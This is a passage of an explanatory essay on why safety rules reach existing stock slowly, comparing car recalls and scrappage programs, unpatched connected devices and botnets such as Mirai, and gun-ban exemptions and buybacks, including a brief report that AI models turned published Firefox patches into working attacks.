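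People who keep an old car go without more than the newest safety feature. An owner who puts off replacing a 2005 sedan because automatic emergency braking has made new cars more expensive probably also goes another year without electronic stability control or a rear camera.

The size of the effect depends on how much a rule costs and how strongly owners respond. Jacobsen and van Benthem estimate that it erases about a seventh of the expected savings from fuel-economy standards, which would make it real but limited. Features such as AEB cost even less, at least by the regulator's estimate. NHTSA put the cost of its 2024 braking rule at about $23 a vehicle, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the average price, which could hardly change anyone's decision to scrap a car. Axios reports that critics, including some in Congress, say advanced safety technology as a whole has raised prices. That complaint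 is more plausible for dozens of features together than for any one of them.

Regulators can also misapply the argument. When NHTSA and the Environmental Protection Agency proposed the fuel-economy freeze in 2018, they estimated that it would prevent about 12,700 deaths, partly because cheaper new cars would replace old ones sooner. Eleven economists, among them Jacobsen and van Benthem, replied in the journal *Science* that the agencies' model made no sense, because it predicted that cheaper new cars would leave the country with about six million fewer vehicles in 2029, when lower prices ought to mean more vehicles. This error raised the estimate of deaths prevented, since in the model a smaller fleet is driven less and has fewer fatal crashes. The Gruenspecht effect is that owners delay scrapping old cars when new ones cost more, which is no reason to expect a larger fleet.

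### Recalls and the Takata airbags

Adding automatic emergency braking (AEB) to a 2005 sedan is impractical because the car lacks the sensors and often the brake controls that the system needs. The remaining options for old vehicles are to repair the equipment they already have or take them off the road.

Recalls are the main way to repair safety defects in cars already on the road. When a manufacturer or NHTSA finds a defect, the manufacturer must write to the owners and offer a free remedy, usually at a dealer. A car is not legally defective because it lacks a safety feature invented later, so a recall can restore the safety the car was supposed to have when new but cannot bring it up to current standards.

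Many owners never take their recalled vehicles in for repair. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2011 that owners had about 65 percent of recalled vehicles fixed within 18 months. Old cars are less likely to be repaired than new ones. They have often changed hands several times, so the recall letter may go to someone who sold the car years ago. Owners of old cars also rarely use dealers for servicing.

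The recall of airbags made by Takata, a Japanese supplier, shows how much effort it takes to make cars already on the road safer. Takata used ammonium nitrate to inflate its airbags. Years of heat and humidity can degrade the chemical until it burns too fast, bursts its metal container and throws fragments at the people in the car. At least 28 people have died this way in the United States. Honda began the first recall in 2008 with a few thousand cars. The recall eventually covered about 67 million airbags in cars from 19 manufacturers, making it the largest in American history.

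Replacement parts were in very short supply, so in 2015 NHTSA took charge of the schedule and gave priority to older vehicles in hot, humid regions. Some early repairs were temporary, because dealers installed new inflators containing the same chemical and later had to replace those too. Manufacturers sent repeated letters, telephoned owners and knocked on doors. Well over four fifths of the airbags have now been dealt with, a much higher share than in an ordinary recall, but several million vehicles still have the original part.

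The unrepaired vehicles include some of the most dangerous. The inflators in certain Hondas and Acuras from the 2001 to 2003 model years ruptured in up to half of laboratory tests, and NHTSA has told owners not to drive these cars. The chemical in the inflators degrades with age, so an unrepaired car becomes more dangerous over time, and its owner also becomes harder to find. A recall that repairs 85 percent of cars therefore removes less than 85 percent of the danger if the unrepaired cars are older than average.

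Manufacturers can now fix some defects without the owner's help. When Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 over its Autopilot driver assistance system, it sent the fix as a software update. Such updates work only for faults that software can fix, in cars built to receive them. Defective physical parts, such as Takata's airbag inflators, still have to be replaced.

### Paying owners to scrap old cars

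A government can also pay people to give up their old cars. The best-known American program of this kind was the Car Allowance Rebate System of 2009, or Cash for Clunkers. An owner who traded in a vehicle rated at 18 miles per gallon or less for a more efficient new one got $3,500 or $4,500 off the price. Dealers then had to destroy the old engine by running it with a sodium silicate solution in place of oil. The program spent about $2.85 billion in roughly two months and scrapped some 680,000 vehicles.

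Congress intended the 2009 Cash for Clunkers program to help carmakers through a recession and reduce fuel use, and economists have criticized it on both counts. By comparing cities with many eligible cars to cities with few, Atif Mian and Amir Sufi estimated that the program produced about 370,000 extra purchases in July and August 2009, but that people would have made nearly all of them by the following March anyway. Shanjun Li, Joshua Linn and Elisheba Spiller estimated that about 45 percent of the money went to people who would have bought a new vehicle without the program. According to Mark Hoekstra, Steven Puller and Jeremy West, the program lowered total spending on new vehicles over the following months because its rules steered buyers to smaller, cheaper models. Others objected that destroying usable cars raised prices for people who could afford only an old one.

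These criticisms matter less for a program meant to change the fleet. Even when a buyer would have bought a new car a few months later anyway, scrapping the trade-in removed an old vehicle that the dealer might otherwise have resold to someone who would have driven it for years. But as with gun buybacks, owners had the most reason to hand over what was worth less than the payment, and many of the cars they traded in for vouchers would not have lasted much longer.

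The bigger problem is the number of vehicles that would have to be bought. The 680,000 vehicles cost an average of roughly $4,200 each and made up about 0.3 percent of the American fleet, or less than three weeks of ordinary scrapping. In 2023 about a fifth of registered vehicles were models without ESC. Buying out a fifth of today's fleet at the same price would cost about $240 billion, much of it for cars that their owners would soon have scrapped anyway.

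The timing of such a program also matters, because a new car has only the safeguards of its model year. In the 2009 model year, HLDI found that front crash prevention was standard on 1 percent of new series and optional on 6 percent. Most people who traded in an old car in the summer of 2009 would have bought one that could not brake by itself, and some of them are probably still driving it.

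## Connected devices that are never patched

Makers of home routers, security cameras and video recorders can often repair them over the internet, while most car recalls require a workshop visit. But millions of devices still in use no longer receive repairs, and criminals take them over to attack other people.

### How insecure devices accumulate

Many devices are insecure from the day someone plugs them in. For years, manufacturers shipped every unit of a model with the same administrator password, and owners rarely changed it because the device worked anyway. Researchers or criminals later find other flaws in the firmware, the software built into the device. The manufacturer can write a software patch to fix them, but on many older devices the owner has to download and install it. Few people check their router for updates while their internet connection works.

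Device makers don't always know what software their products contain. Chip manufacturers supply basic software with their chips, and device makers add their own programs on top, often without updating what lies underneath. *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a 2026 review by Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed machines, reports that more than 500,000 machines were still running a small web server called Boa in July 2026. Boa's developers abandoned it in 2005. Owners generally can't replace such a component because consumer firmware comes as a single package that the maker has digitally signed.

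Eventually the maker stops issuing patches, but the device keeps working. *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (Kang, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people expect to use connected devices for about a decade, much longer than makers commit to maintaining the phone apps that control them. The team examined 61,500 such apps that had disappeared from Google's app store or had gone at least two years without an update, and found publicly known security risks in 73.6 percent. That figure is rough, because an attacker could not necessarily exploit every flaw, and in a sample of 100 apps that the team's software had classed as controlling a device, 33 did not.

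### Mirai and its successors

A botnet is a group of devices that criminals have infected with malicious software and control remotely, usually through command servers. Its operators often use it, or rent it out, for denial-of-service attacks, in which the devices flood a website or network with so much traffic that real users can't get through.

Infected devices mostly harm people other than their owners. A camera used in an attack that takes a company's website offline for an afternoon still shows its owner the driveway. The owner therefore has little reason to spend time or money on a fix, and the company has no access to the camera.

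The best-known botnet, Mirai, grew out of a protection racket aimed at companies that hosted servers for the computer game Minecraft. These companies lost customers when their servers slowed down. In 2016, the founders of a firm that sold protection against denial-of-service attacks built Mirai with a third man and used it to attack the servers they offered to protect. Mirai spread to routers, cameras and video recorders that still had their default passwords. That September, it took the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs offline with about 620 gigabits of traffic per second, one of the largest attacks recorded until then.

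Around the start of October 2016, one of the creators published Mirai's source code. Later that month, someone used it to attack Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and cut many users off from Twitter, Netflix, PayPal and other services. An attack in November took more than 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline. All three creators pleaded guilty and helped investigators, but other criminals already had the code and produced dozens of variants. Censys cites a report by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that ranked Mirai traffic as the third most common type of network-layer denial-of-service attack in early 2025.

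Much larger attacks have since come from Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai that researchers first identified in 2024, and Kimwolf, an offshoot that infects Android devices. On 19 March 2026, American authorities seized domains and servers used by Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, while Canadian and German police targeted the operators. The four botnets had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. Some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, nearly 50 times the traffic that hit Krebs.

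The takedown worked at first, leaving only 9 percent of Aisuru's reported command servers active. But within four months, the number of reported servers was more than double its level before the takedown. Censys took these figures from a public database of sightings submitted by volunteers, so part of the growth may reflect more reporting. Kimwolf appears to be inactive, but it had split into more than 20 competing botnets, according to Nokia, a network equipment company that took part in the operation. Over the same period, the number of devices taking part in attacks each day rose from about one million to between eight and nine million.

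Seizing servers did not repair the infected devices, so other operators could recruit them again. The number of exposed devices of the kind Kimwolf targets fell by just over 500 right after the takedown and has since returned to roughly its level of a year earlier.

A botnet operator needs thousands of devices, and each additional one makes the attack stronger, so the number of old devices in use matters more to the operator than the number of old guns matters to a criminal who needs only one. Reducing the number of old devices therefore helps, but the reduction has to be large. Suppose three million devices can each send 10 megabits per second, for a total of 30 terabits per second. If owners replaced nine tenths of them with secure models, the remaining 300,000 could still send 3 terabits per second, almost five times the attack on Krebs. Large websites are better defended now than in 2016,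 but many small ones are not.

### Measuring what stays unpatched

In *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026) measured how much real firmware remains vulnerable to known attacks. The team, from Arizona State University and a German research center, collected 9,156 firmware versions from eight brands of routers and cameras. They got 3,569 of these, from 566 device models, to run in software that imitates the device. They then tried 54 attacks that were already public and filtered out crashes that seemed to come from the imitation or from unrelated faults.

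At least one attack worked on 312 of the 566 models. For 181 models, an attack worked even on the latest firmware, and the maker had not publicly listed the model as affected. The researchers estimated that about 1.04 million devices of these 181 models were visible on the public internet.

Tay and colleagues found about 1.88 million vulnerable devices online that makers no longer supported, compared with about 60,800 that were still supported. The choice of attacks probably explains some of that gap, because nearly half of the attacks came from a collection that mostly covers flaws published between 2010 and 2019, which newer models are less likely to have.

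The team checked 60 of its 422 previously undisclosed findings by hand and confirmed 47. Nine of the other 13 were real crashes caused by a different flaw from the one tested, so the totals for specific flaws are somewhat too high. The counts of devices online are probably too low, because many home devices sit behind a router that hides them from internet scans.

Flaws keep turning up after support ends. Of the 467 combinations of model and working attack that the team found, 328 emerged after the model's end-of-support date. *A Measurement Study on the (In)security of End-of-Life (EoL) Embedded Devices* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern for the router brand D-Link, where researchers had discovered 182 of 294 flaws after support ended. Over ten months in 2020 and 2021, the study also counted more than two million active devices of discontinued models from D-Link,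 TP-Link and Netgear. Nearly 300,000 were still running five years after the maker discontinued them.

Longer support would help only if makers used the time to fix flaws. Of the 312 vulnerable models in the 2026 study, 139 were still supported when an attack that worked on them became public, but makers neither acknowledged nor patched the problem in 109 of those. These 109 models account for about 850,000 devices online. Makers patched about half of the flaws they acknowledged (54 of 107, counting each flaw separately for each model). Most of those patches were for supported models, and makers usually said they left the rest unpatched because support had ended.

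### What product-security laws require

Britain and the European Union have passed laws requiring connected products to be more secure, but neither law requires makers to repair the devices people already had at home when the rules began.

The British rules took effect on 29 April 2024. The government's policy paper *The UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Product Security) regime* explains that each unit must either have a unique password that is not easy to guess or let the user choose one. The maker must say how to report security problems and publish the minimum period for which it will provide security updates. It can choose a short period, as long as it tells buyers.

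The *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* exempts products that a business has already supplied to a customer, but not those still in the supply chain. According to *PSTI*, an industry guide from the British safety charity Electrical Safety First, the rules applied at once, even to products already placed on the market. A shop therefore couldn't keep selling old cameras with a shared default password, but a household that had bought one the week before could keep using it.

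Ministers can extend the duties to used products, according to the Act's official explanatory notes, *Product Security And Telecommunications Infrastructure 2022*. That would affect businesses that sell second-hand devices, but it would do nothing about a router that a household keeps for ten years.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is stricter about updates, but most of it does not apply until 11 December 2027. It requires makers to sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. Where applicable, automatic security updates must be on by default. Makers must handle security flaws for as long as they expect people to use the product, and for at least five years unless the expected use is shorter.

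| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules apply from | 29 April 2024 | 11 December 2027 |
| Length of security support | Maker chooses and must publish it | Expected period of use, normally at least five years |
| Unsold units already with distributors | Covered | Exempt |
| Units already in homes | Exempt | Exempt, but makers must report attacks that exploit flaws in them |

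Products placed on the EU market before 11 December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later. Ordinary security patches generally don't count as substantial modifications, so a maker can repair an old device without bringing it up to the new standard. The exemption also covers units that a distributor has bought but not yet sold, so a shop could legally sell a noncompliant camera in 2028.

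Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to notify authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. The independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu (2026) confirms that this duty applies regardless of when the maker sold the product and that the reporting platform opened that day. Makers must also inform affected users, who can then unplug the device, but the Act does not require makers to patch exempt products.

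As with cars, the rules affect the devices in use only as owners replace old ones, and short support periods could leave many devices unpatched even after that. If sales were constant and every device lasted ten years but makers supported it for only five, half the devices in use would be out of support at any time. The EU rule avoids this only if makers base the support period on how long people actually keep their devices and regulators check that they do.

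National rules also cover only some of the devices that can be used against a victim, because a camera in one country can be used to attack a website in another. After the March 2026 takedown, traffic from Brazil replaced much of Kimwolf's disrupted American traffic. A British company may gain little from British rules until other countries adopt similar ones. The British government is reviewing its rules, and TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026) reports that officials were asking businesses in August how the requirements were working.

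### Repairing devices from a distance

The internet connection that exposes an old device to criminals can sometimes also let the maker, the internet provider or the police repair it. An old gun or a downloaded AI model has no such connection.

Automatic updates work best because the owner doesn't have to do anything, but they still depend on how quickly the maker prepares and sends each patch. *Aftershock* (2026) studied flaws in Linux, the software at the core of Android phones. Across eight cases, fixes took a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones after Linux developers published them, and every fix took more than 60 days. Eight cases are too few for a precise estimate. But Google is a large company with its own phones and version of Android, so a small camera brand is unlikely to be faster.

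Internet providers can identify customers with infected devices and restrict their connections. In a study published in 2019, Orçun Çetin and colleagues tested this with 220 customers in the Netherlands whose devices had Mirai. The provider put some customers in a "walled garden", which blocked most of the internet until they dealt with the infection, and 92 percent of those infections were gone within 14 days. Email warnings alone had no measurable effect. But 58 to 74 percent of infections also disappeared among customers who received no warning, partly because restarting a device removes Mirai from its memory. The walled garden therefore raised the removal rate by 18 to 34 percentage points. Only about 5 percent of customers who got rid of Mirai caught it again in the following five months.

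Those results may not apply to malicious software that survives a restart, or to devices that no one can patch. Providers also have little incentive to make the effort, since they pay for the support calls while most of the benefit goes to victims on other networks. They can instead filter out attack traffic, which protects victims without annoying customers but leaves the devices infected.

Some owners act when they learn of a problem. *Am I Infected?* (2025) reports on a large service in Japan that checks users' devices for security risks. After a warning, many users with unsupported devices dealt with the problem, but few users whose devices had a risky remote-access feature open did so. People who use such a service are probably more worried about security than the average router owner, so warnings sent to all owners would likely achieve less.

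Police can also clean devices directly if a court allows it. In December 2023, the FBI removed malicious software from hundreds of American routers that Chinese state-backed hackers had taken over, most of them Cisco and Netgear models their makers no longer supported. Agents changed settings to keep the hackers out, but restarting a router undid the change. A similar operation in early 2024 targeted Moobot, a relative of Mirai that Russian military intelligence was using. Agents blocked remote access to the routers, but a router became vulnerable again if its owner reset it without choosing a new password.

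These clean-ups remove an infection without fixing the flaw that let it in. A court in one country also can't normally authorize changes to devices in another. A mistake could disable equipment people rely on. Clean-ups are most useful against a botnet whose infected devices are mostly in one country, especially if owners replace or patch the devices soon afterwards.

An organization can order the replacement of equipment it owns. According to a February 2026 fact sheet on IC3, the FBI's internet crime site, state-backed hackers were using unsupported routers, firewalls and similar equipment to enter networks. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has ordered federal civilian agencies to replace such equipment. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* reports that agencies had three months to list the affected equipment and have a year, until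 February 2027, to remove devices whose support had already ended. It is too early to judge the result. The order should work where agencies comply, because it removes the flawed devices, but it does not apply to state governments, companies or households.

### When a published fix helps attackers

Publishing a patch can also show attackers the flaw it corrects. Turning that knowledge into a working attack used to take a skilled person's time, which gave users some protection while they waited for the update.

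AI has greatly weakened that protection. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes a test, published on 29 October 2026, of fixes for the Firefox web browser that developers had made public but not yet delivered to users. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Hosted models could do similar work earlier. In June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that an Anthropic model had produced working attacks from recent Firefox and Windows patches. Anthropic can cut off users who misuse its model, but no one can do that to people running downloaded copies of GLM 5.3.

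When attacks can be written faster, exposure grows proportionally most for people who used to patch quickly enough. Suppose an update arrives 30 days after the fix becomes public. If writing an attack takes 25 days, users are exposed for 5 days, but if it takes one day, they are exposed for 29. For a device that waits 181 days, exposure rises only from 156 days to 180. The greater problem for slow patchers is that criminals can now write attacks for flaws that were not worth the labor before.

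There are also more flaws to patch. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 serious flaws that notable organizations published in June 2026, more than three times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. Much of the increase may come from defenders getting better at finding flaws, which helps if patches follow. But companies often have to test a patch and shut down a system to install it, so a surge of patches can leave them further behind.

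Developers can reduce the danger by delivering a fix to users before publishing its details, or at least at the same time. This works for a browser that updates itself within days, but it does little for routers and cameras that get updates months later, and nothing for those that are no longer supported.

A patch for a new device can make an old one less safe. Makers reuse code, so a flaw in a current router may also exist in a discontinued one. Tay and colleagues found that 13 of the 41 attacks that worked on an unsupported model also worked on a supported one. If the maker patches only the newer model, attackers can learn from the patch what to try on the older one. Epoch AI tested a browser whose source code is public, so attacks on router firmware may cost more than $1,000. But an attacker can keep trying to break into an unsupported router for as long as its owner keeps it plugged in.

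## Firearms and magazines exempted from new bans

American gun laws tend to exempt what people already own, as the British and European rules on connected devices do. The best-studied case is the federal ban on assault weapons and large-capacity magazines, which took effect on 13 September 1994 and expired ten years later.

### What Congress banned and what it exempted

The law used "assault weapon" to mean certain semiautomatic guns, which fire one bullet per trigger pull and load the next one automatically. It banned 18 models and variations by name, along with any other semiautomatic that had two or more military-style features, such as a folding stock and a bayonet mount on a rifle. It separately banned most magazines (the containers that feed cartridges into a gun) that held more than ten cartridges.

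The features listed in the ban had little to do with how the guns worked, according to *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), a study funded by the Justice Department. Manufacturers could remove a flash hider or a bayonet mount and go on selling much the same gun. The assault weapon that criminals used most often was Intratec's TEC-9. Intratec brought out a legal version, the AB-10 (for "after ban"), which still accepted the TEC-9's old 32-round magazines.

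Assault weapons and large magazines made before the law took effect remained legal to own and sell. Americans then had more than 1.5 million assault weapons and nearly 25 million guns with large magazines, though the survey behind the second figure also counted magazines that held exactly ten rounds. Gun industry sources estimated that at least 25 million large magazines were available in 1995.

The exemption mattered more for magazines than for guns, partly because criminals used large magazines far more often than assault weapons. Assault weapons made up about 2 percent of crime guns before the ban, while guns with large magazines made up 14 to 26 percent. Old magazines also fit many new guns that the law didn't cover, so a buyer could still equip a 1996 pistol with a large magazine made in 1993, which the law was meant to prevent. The magazines were also cheap. Distributors advertised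 large magazines for the TEC-9, a gun that cost about $260 in the early 1990s, at an average of $16.50.

### The rush before the deadline

*Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban* (Roth and Koper, 1999) covers only 1994 to 1996 because Congress had asked for an evaluation within 30 months. It reports that advertised prices of some assault weapons rose by upwards of 50 percent during the debate in Congress, as dealers and collectors speculated that the guns would become scarce. Manufacturers responded by producing more than twice as many in 1994 as in an average year from 1989 to 1993. Since the leading makers had averaged about 100,000 a year, the increase added roughly another 100,000 guns, nearly all of them exempt from the ban. Prices then fell back. *Impact of the 1994 Federal Assault Weapons Ban on Gun Markets* (Koper and Roth, 2002) concludes that what makers and buyers expect of a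 law can change the market before the law takes effect.

The 2004 study followed prices for longer. Assault rifles cost almost a third more in 1995 than in 1993 but had returned to their old price by 1996. Assault pistol prices stayed roughly the same through the 1990s, while cheap handguns popular with criminals fell 13 percent in price between 1994 and 1999, so the banned pistols became more expensive by comparison. Handgun magazines more than doubled in price between 1993 and 1995, and in 1998 they still cost nearly 80 percent more than before the ban. Rifle magazines returned to about their old price.

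The stock of exempt magazines also grew, because importers could bring in foreign magazines made before the ban. They imported about 4.8 million from 1994 through 2000, most of them in 1999, and had permission to import 47 million. Importers had to certify when the magazines were made, but American officials could hardly check those dates.

### What police recovered

Gun crime was falling throughout the 1990s, so Koper and colleagues measured the banned products' share of the guns that police recovered rather than their number. Assault weapons' share fell in all six places studied, by 17 to 72 percent and mostly by about a third, but the share of guns with large magazines did not fall.

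| Place | Guns counted | Assault weapons, before and after the ban | Guns with large magazines, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | All guns recovered | 1.9%, then 1.3% | 13.5%, then 12.4% |
| Milwaukee | Guns recovered in murder cases | 5.9%, then 4.9% | 20.9%, then 32.4% |
| Anchorage and other parts of Alaska | Guns from serious crimes (handguns only for magazines) | 3.6%, then 2.1% | 26.2%, then 22.4% |

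The "after" figures start in 1995 and end between 1998 and 2003. Some are based on very few guns. Milwaukee's decline in assault weapons is a difference between 15 guns and 13. Neither of the Alaskan changes is statistically significant. In Baltimore, large magazines became less common among all recovered guns by 2002 and 2003, but not among guns from violent crimes.

National data show a steeper decline in assault weapons, from 5.4 percent of traced guns in 1992–93 to 1.6 percent in 2001–02. A trace is a search by the federal firearms agency, ATF, for a gun's first retail buyer. Part of that decline probably occurred because many police departments began requesting traces on more of the guns they recovered in the 1990s. Suppose a department recovers 100 guns a year, two of them assault weapons, and requests traces on only 20, including one of the assault weapons. Assault weapons are then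 5 percent of its traces. If the department starts tracing every gun, the figure drops to 2 percent even though the mix of recovered guns hasn't changed.

Assault pistols account for most of the decline. The trend for assault rifles is unclear, partly because police records often don't distinguish a banned rifle from its legal successor.

None of this shows that the ban saved lives. *Impact of the 1994 Federal Assault Weapon Ban on Gun Violence Outcomes* (Koper and Roth, 2001) estimated that gun murders in 1995 were about 7 percent below the level expected from earlier trends, but one year of data could not rule out chance. The later finding that criminals had not cut back on large magazines made it even harder to credit the ban. Koper and colleagues thought such a law could reduce gunshot victims by about 5 percent at most. They based that on data from Jersey City, where attacks with more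 than ten shots produced nearly 5 percent of the victims of handgun attacks, though the data included only six such attacks.

### Why ten years was too short

Koper and colleagues argued that the exemption guaranteed the ban would take effect gradually. Prices would rise only once the old stock ran short, which might take many years. Fewer criminals would then be willing to pay or to spend time searching.

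A rough calculation suggests that magazines never reached that point. If owners lost, broke or threw away 2 percent of the original 25 million each year, about 20 million would have remained when the ban expired. The 4.8 million magazines imported by 2000 would have brought the total back to 25 million. The 2 percent rate is a guess, but even at 4 percent, about 17 million of the original magazines would have remained.

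Some evidence suggests that the ban was starting to work when it ended. The Washington Post reported in 2011 that the share of guns recovered by Virginia police that had large magazines began to fall around 1998, reached a low of about a tenth in 2004, and rose to about a fifth by 2010. That is one state, and something other than the law may have changed. But a 2018 study by Koper and four colleagues found a similar rebound elsewhere, where the share of crime guns that take large magazines grew by 33 to 112 percent after the ban expired.

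A new ban with the same exemption would leave far more rifles and magazines in legal use than the 1994 ban did. The industry's trade association estimates that Americans now own around 30 million AR-15s and similar rifles, and that hundreds of millions of large magazines have been sold since 1990. These figures help the industry in court and include items that have since been lost or broken, but the increase since 1994 would be large even if they were far too high.

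### Magazine limits and mass shootings

Several states kept or passed bans of their own after 2004, and most research since then has looked at mass shootings. Louis Klarevas, Andrew Conner and David Hemenway studied 69 attacks between 1990 and 2017 in which a shooter killed at least six people. Attacks with large magazines had an average death toll 62 percent higher than the others. Shootings that killed at least six people happened more than twice as often, relative to population, in states without a magazine ban as in states with one.

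In a 2020 review, Koper estimated that magazine limits could reduce deaths in mass shootings by 11 to 15 percent and the number of people shot by a quarter, but said these figures were likely upper bounds. He wrote that the effects might take several years to appear, depending on how a law treats magazines that people already own.

The RAND Corporation's review of gun policy research is more cautious. Its 2024 edition found "limited" evidence that magazine bans reduce mass shootings, one step above "inconclusive", its rating for assault weapon bans. RAND published a newer edition in January 2026.

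Gary Kleck, a criminologist at Florida State University, doubts that magazine size matters much. His *Brief of Professor Gary Kleck and FPC Action Foundation as Amici Curiae*, written with a gun-rights group for a Supreme Court case, argues that shooters rarely fire enough rounds for a larger magazine to make a difference, and that bystanders almost never take advantage of the pause while a shooter reloads. The brief is advocacy, but one of its objections is serious. Other factors can explain why attackers with large magazines fire more shots and kill more people. Someone who plans to kill many people may choose a large magazine for that purpose, so comparing death tolls can't separate the magazine's effect from the killer's intention. Without a large magazine, he might have brought several small ones.

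Comparing states avoids that problem but has others. The comparison covers only 69 attacks in 28 years, and states that restrict magazines also tend to have stricter gun laws in general. It is also a little surprising that laws with large exemptions would make so much difference. One possible explanation is that mass shooters often buy their guns new. In a study funded by the National Institute of Justice, 77 percent of mass shooters whose purchases researchers could establish had bought at least some of their guns legally. A person with no criminal contacts who buys from a gun shop can get only what the shop is allowed to sell.

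State laws differ in how they treat the old stock, which could make them more informative than the federal ban. The Vermont Legislative Research Service's *Bans on Assault Weapons and Large Capacity Magazines* lists eleven states and the District of Columbia with assault weapon bans. Washington state lets owners keep older assault weapons and pass them on without registration. California and Connecticut require registration and prohibit transfers, so an exempt gun should leave the legal market when its owner dies, while the District exempted no older weapons at all. But Klarevas and colleagues recorded only whether a state had a magazine ban, so their results can't show whether stricter treatment of the old stock helps.

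A state's stock can also grow through purchases made in other states. Maryland has banned sales of magazines over ten rounds since 2013, but its residents could still buy them elsewhere and bring them home. In 2017 the news site The Trace reported that Baltimore police were recovering more guns with large magazines.

### The case before the Supreme Court

A Supreme Court ruling may soon make much of this debate about rifles moot. The court heard *Viramontes v. Cook County*, a challenge to the assault weapon ban in the county that includes Chicago, and a similar case from Connecticut on 2 December 2026. The justices looked closely divided, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* (2026). The court normally rules by early July.

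About a dozen states have laws that depend on the outcome, Scripps News reports in *Supreme Court seems split on whether assault weapons bans violate the Second* (2026). It is unclear whether Cook County will remain in the case, Seidel writes in *Assault weapons ban case could hinge on two 2nd Amendment rulings*, but the court could effectively strike down bans nationwide through the Connecticut case alone. If the challengers win, dealers could sell new rifles of the kinds those states now ban, and exemptions for old ones would no longer matter. Magazine limits face separate lawsuits.

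### How old guns reach criminals

Even in a country with hundreds of millions of guns, the number of exempt guns in existence can be a poor guide to how many of them criminals can get. Assault pistols still existed after 1994, but fewer of them turned up in crime. Koper and colleagues presume that many were in the hands of collectors and speculators, and suggest that criminals who had one became less willing to risk losing it to the police.

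Guns wear out very slowly, but police seizures remove criminals' guns faster. American police now ask ATF to trace roughly half a million guns a year, about a tenth of a percent of the country's guns but a much larger share of those in criminal hands.

Most criminals also do not buy their guns from licensed dealers. In prison surveys from the years before the ban, about a fifth of adult gun offenders said they had, and the share later fell to 14 percent. The rest relied on friends, relatives, thieves and street sellers. Street prices can be three to six times the legal price in places with strict laws and few guns. A rise in the legal price also gives an owner less reason to sell to someone who can't pass a background check. Magazines are cheap enough that even doubling their price hardly matters to someone who can afford the gun.

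Trace data show how fast guns move through these channels by measuring "time to crime," the period between a gun's first retail sale and its recovery by police. In an ATF study of 17 cities in the 1990s, guns less than three years old made up 30 to 54 percent of those police took from people aged 18 to 24, depending on the city. Nearly half of the guns that ATF traced to a buyer between 2017 and 2021 had a time to crime of under three years.

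Guns less than three years old are traced far more often than their share of the stock would predict. The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimated that American civilians owned 393 million guns in 2017, and dealers sell about 15 million new ones in a typical year. Guns less than three years old therefore make up roughly an eighth of the stock. If they are nearly half of traced guns, a recent gun is about six times as likely as an older one to be traced.

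A safeguard on new guns could therefore affect crime sooner than the size of the old stock suggests. But a surge in sales in 2020 made traced guns unusually young for a while. More importantly, recent guns are currently at least as good for crime as old ones. If new guns had a feature that criminals disliked, more criminals would presumably look for older guns, and the trace data can't show how many would succeed.

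### Personalized guns

A personalized or "smart" gun fires only for an authorized user, identified by a fingerprint, a face or a radio tag in a ring or watch. Its lock could prevent a toddler from firing a parent's pistol or a thief from using a stolen one, at least until someone disables the lock. It would not stop an owner from committing a crime with his own gun.

Very few Americans own a personalized handgun, and an attempt to require them seems to have made them even less common. Under a 2002 New Jersey law, once personalized handguns were on sale anywhere in the country, dealers in the state would have to stop selling other handguns about three years later. When shops in California and Maryland planned to sell a German model, the Armatix iP1, gun owners who feared this would bring the New Jersey restriction into effect protested, some made threats, and the shops dropped their plans.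 In 2019 New Jersey replaced the mandate with a rule that dealers must offer at least one personalized gun once the state has approved a model.

Even a successful national mandate would replace ordinary guns slowly. If Americans started with 400 million ordinary guns, bought 15 million new guns a year, all of them personalized, and 1 percent of all guns broke or disappeared annually, 28 percent of guns would be personalized after ten years and about 360 million ordinary ones would remain.

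Rear cameras prevent accidents in proportion to coverage, but personalized guns would prevent fewer, because many households own several guns and a child needs to find only one that works. If 28 percent of guns were personalized and spread at random, only about 2 percent of homes with three guns would have only personalized ones. That figure would be higher if worried parents replaced all their guns at once, but adding a personalized gun does not make the older guns in a home any safer.

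A locked box works for a gun of any age and costs much less than replacing the gun. Laws that penalize owners who leave guns within a child's reach also apply to both old and new guns. RAND gives its highest rating to the evidence that these laws reduce suicides and accidental shootings among young people. For this kind of harm, a safeguard separate from the gun seems clearly better than one available only by buying a new one.

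### Australia's buyback

Australia tried to remove the newly banned guns that people already owned. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996, the federal and state governments agreed to ban semiautomatic rifles and most semiautomatic and pump-action shotguns. Owners had to give up these guns and were paid roughly their market value. By the end of 1997 the authorities had collected about 650,000 guns, or around a fifth of the country's total by the usual estimate. An American program of the same relative size would have to collect some 80 million guns, which would cost about $40 billion even at only $500 each.

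Australia made the ban compulsory, so owners had to hand in even the banned guns they wanted to keep. It also has no land borders and made few guns of the banned types, so owners could not easily replace them.

Gun deaths in Australia were already falling before 1996, but Simon Chapman and colleagues reported in 2016 that the decline had then sped up from about 3 percent a year to about 5. Australia had 13 mass shootings with at least five victims killed in the 18 years up to Port Arthur, and none in the following two decades. But suicides and homicides by other means, which had been rising, also began to fall after 1996, so Chapman's team concluded that it could not determine whether the gun laws had caused the faster decline in gun deaths.

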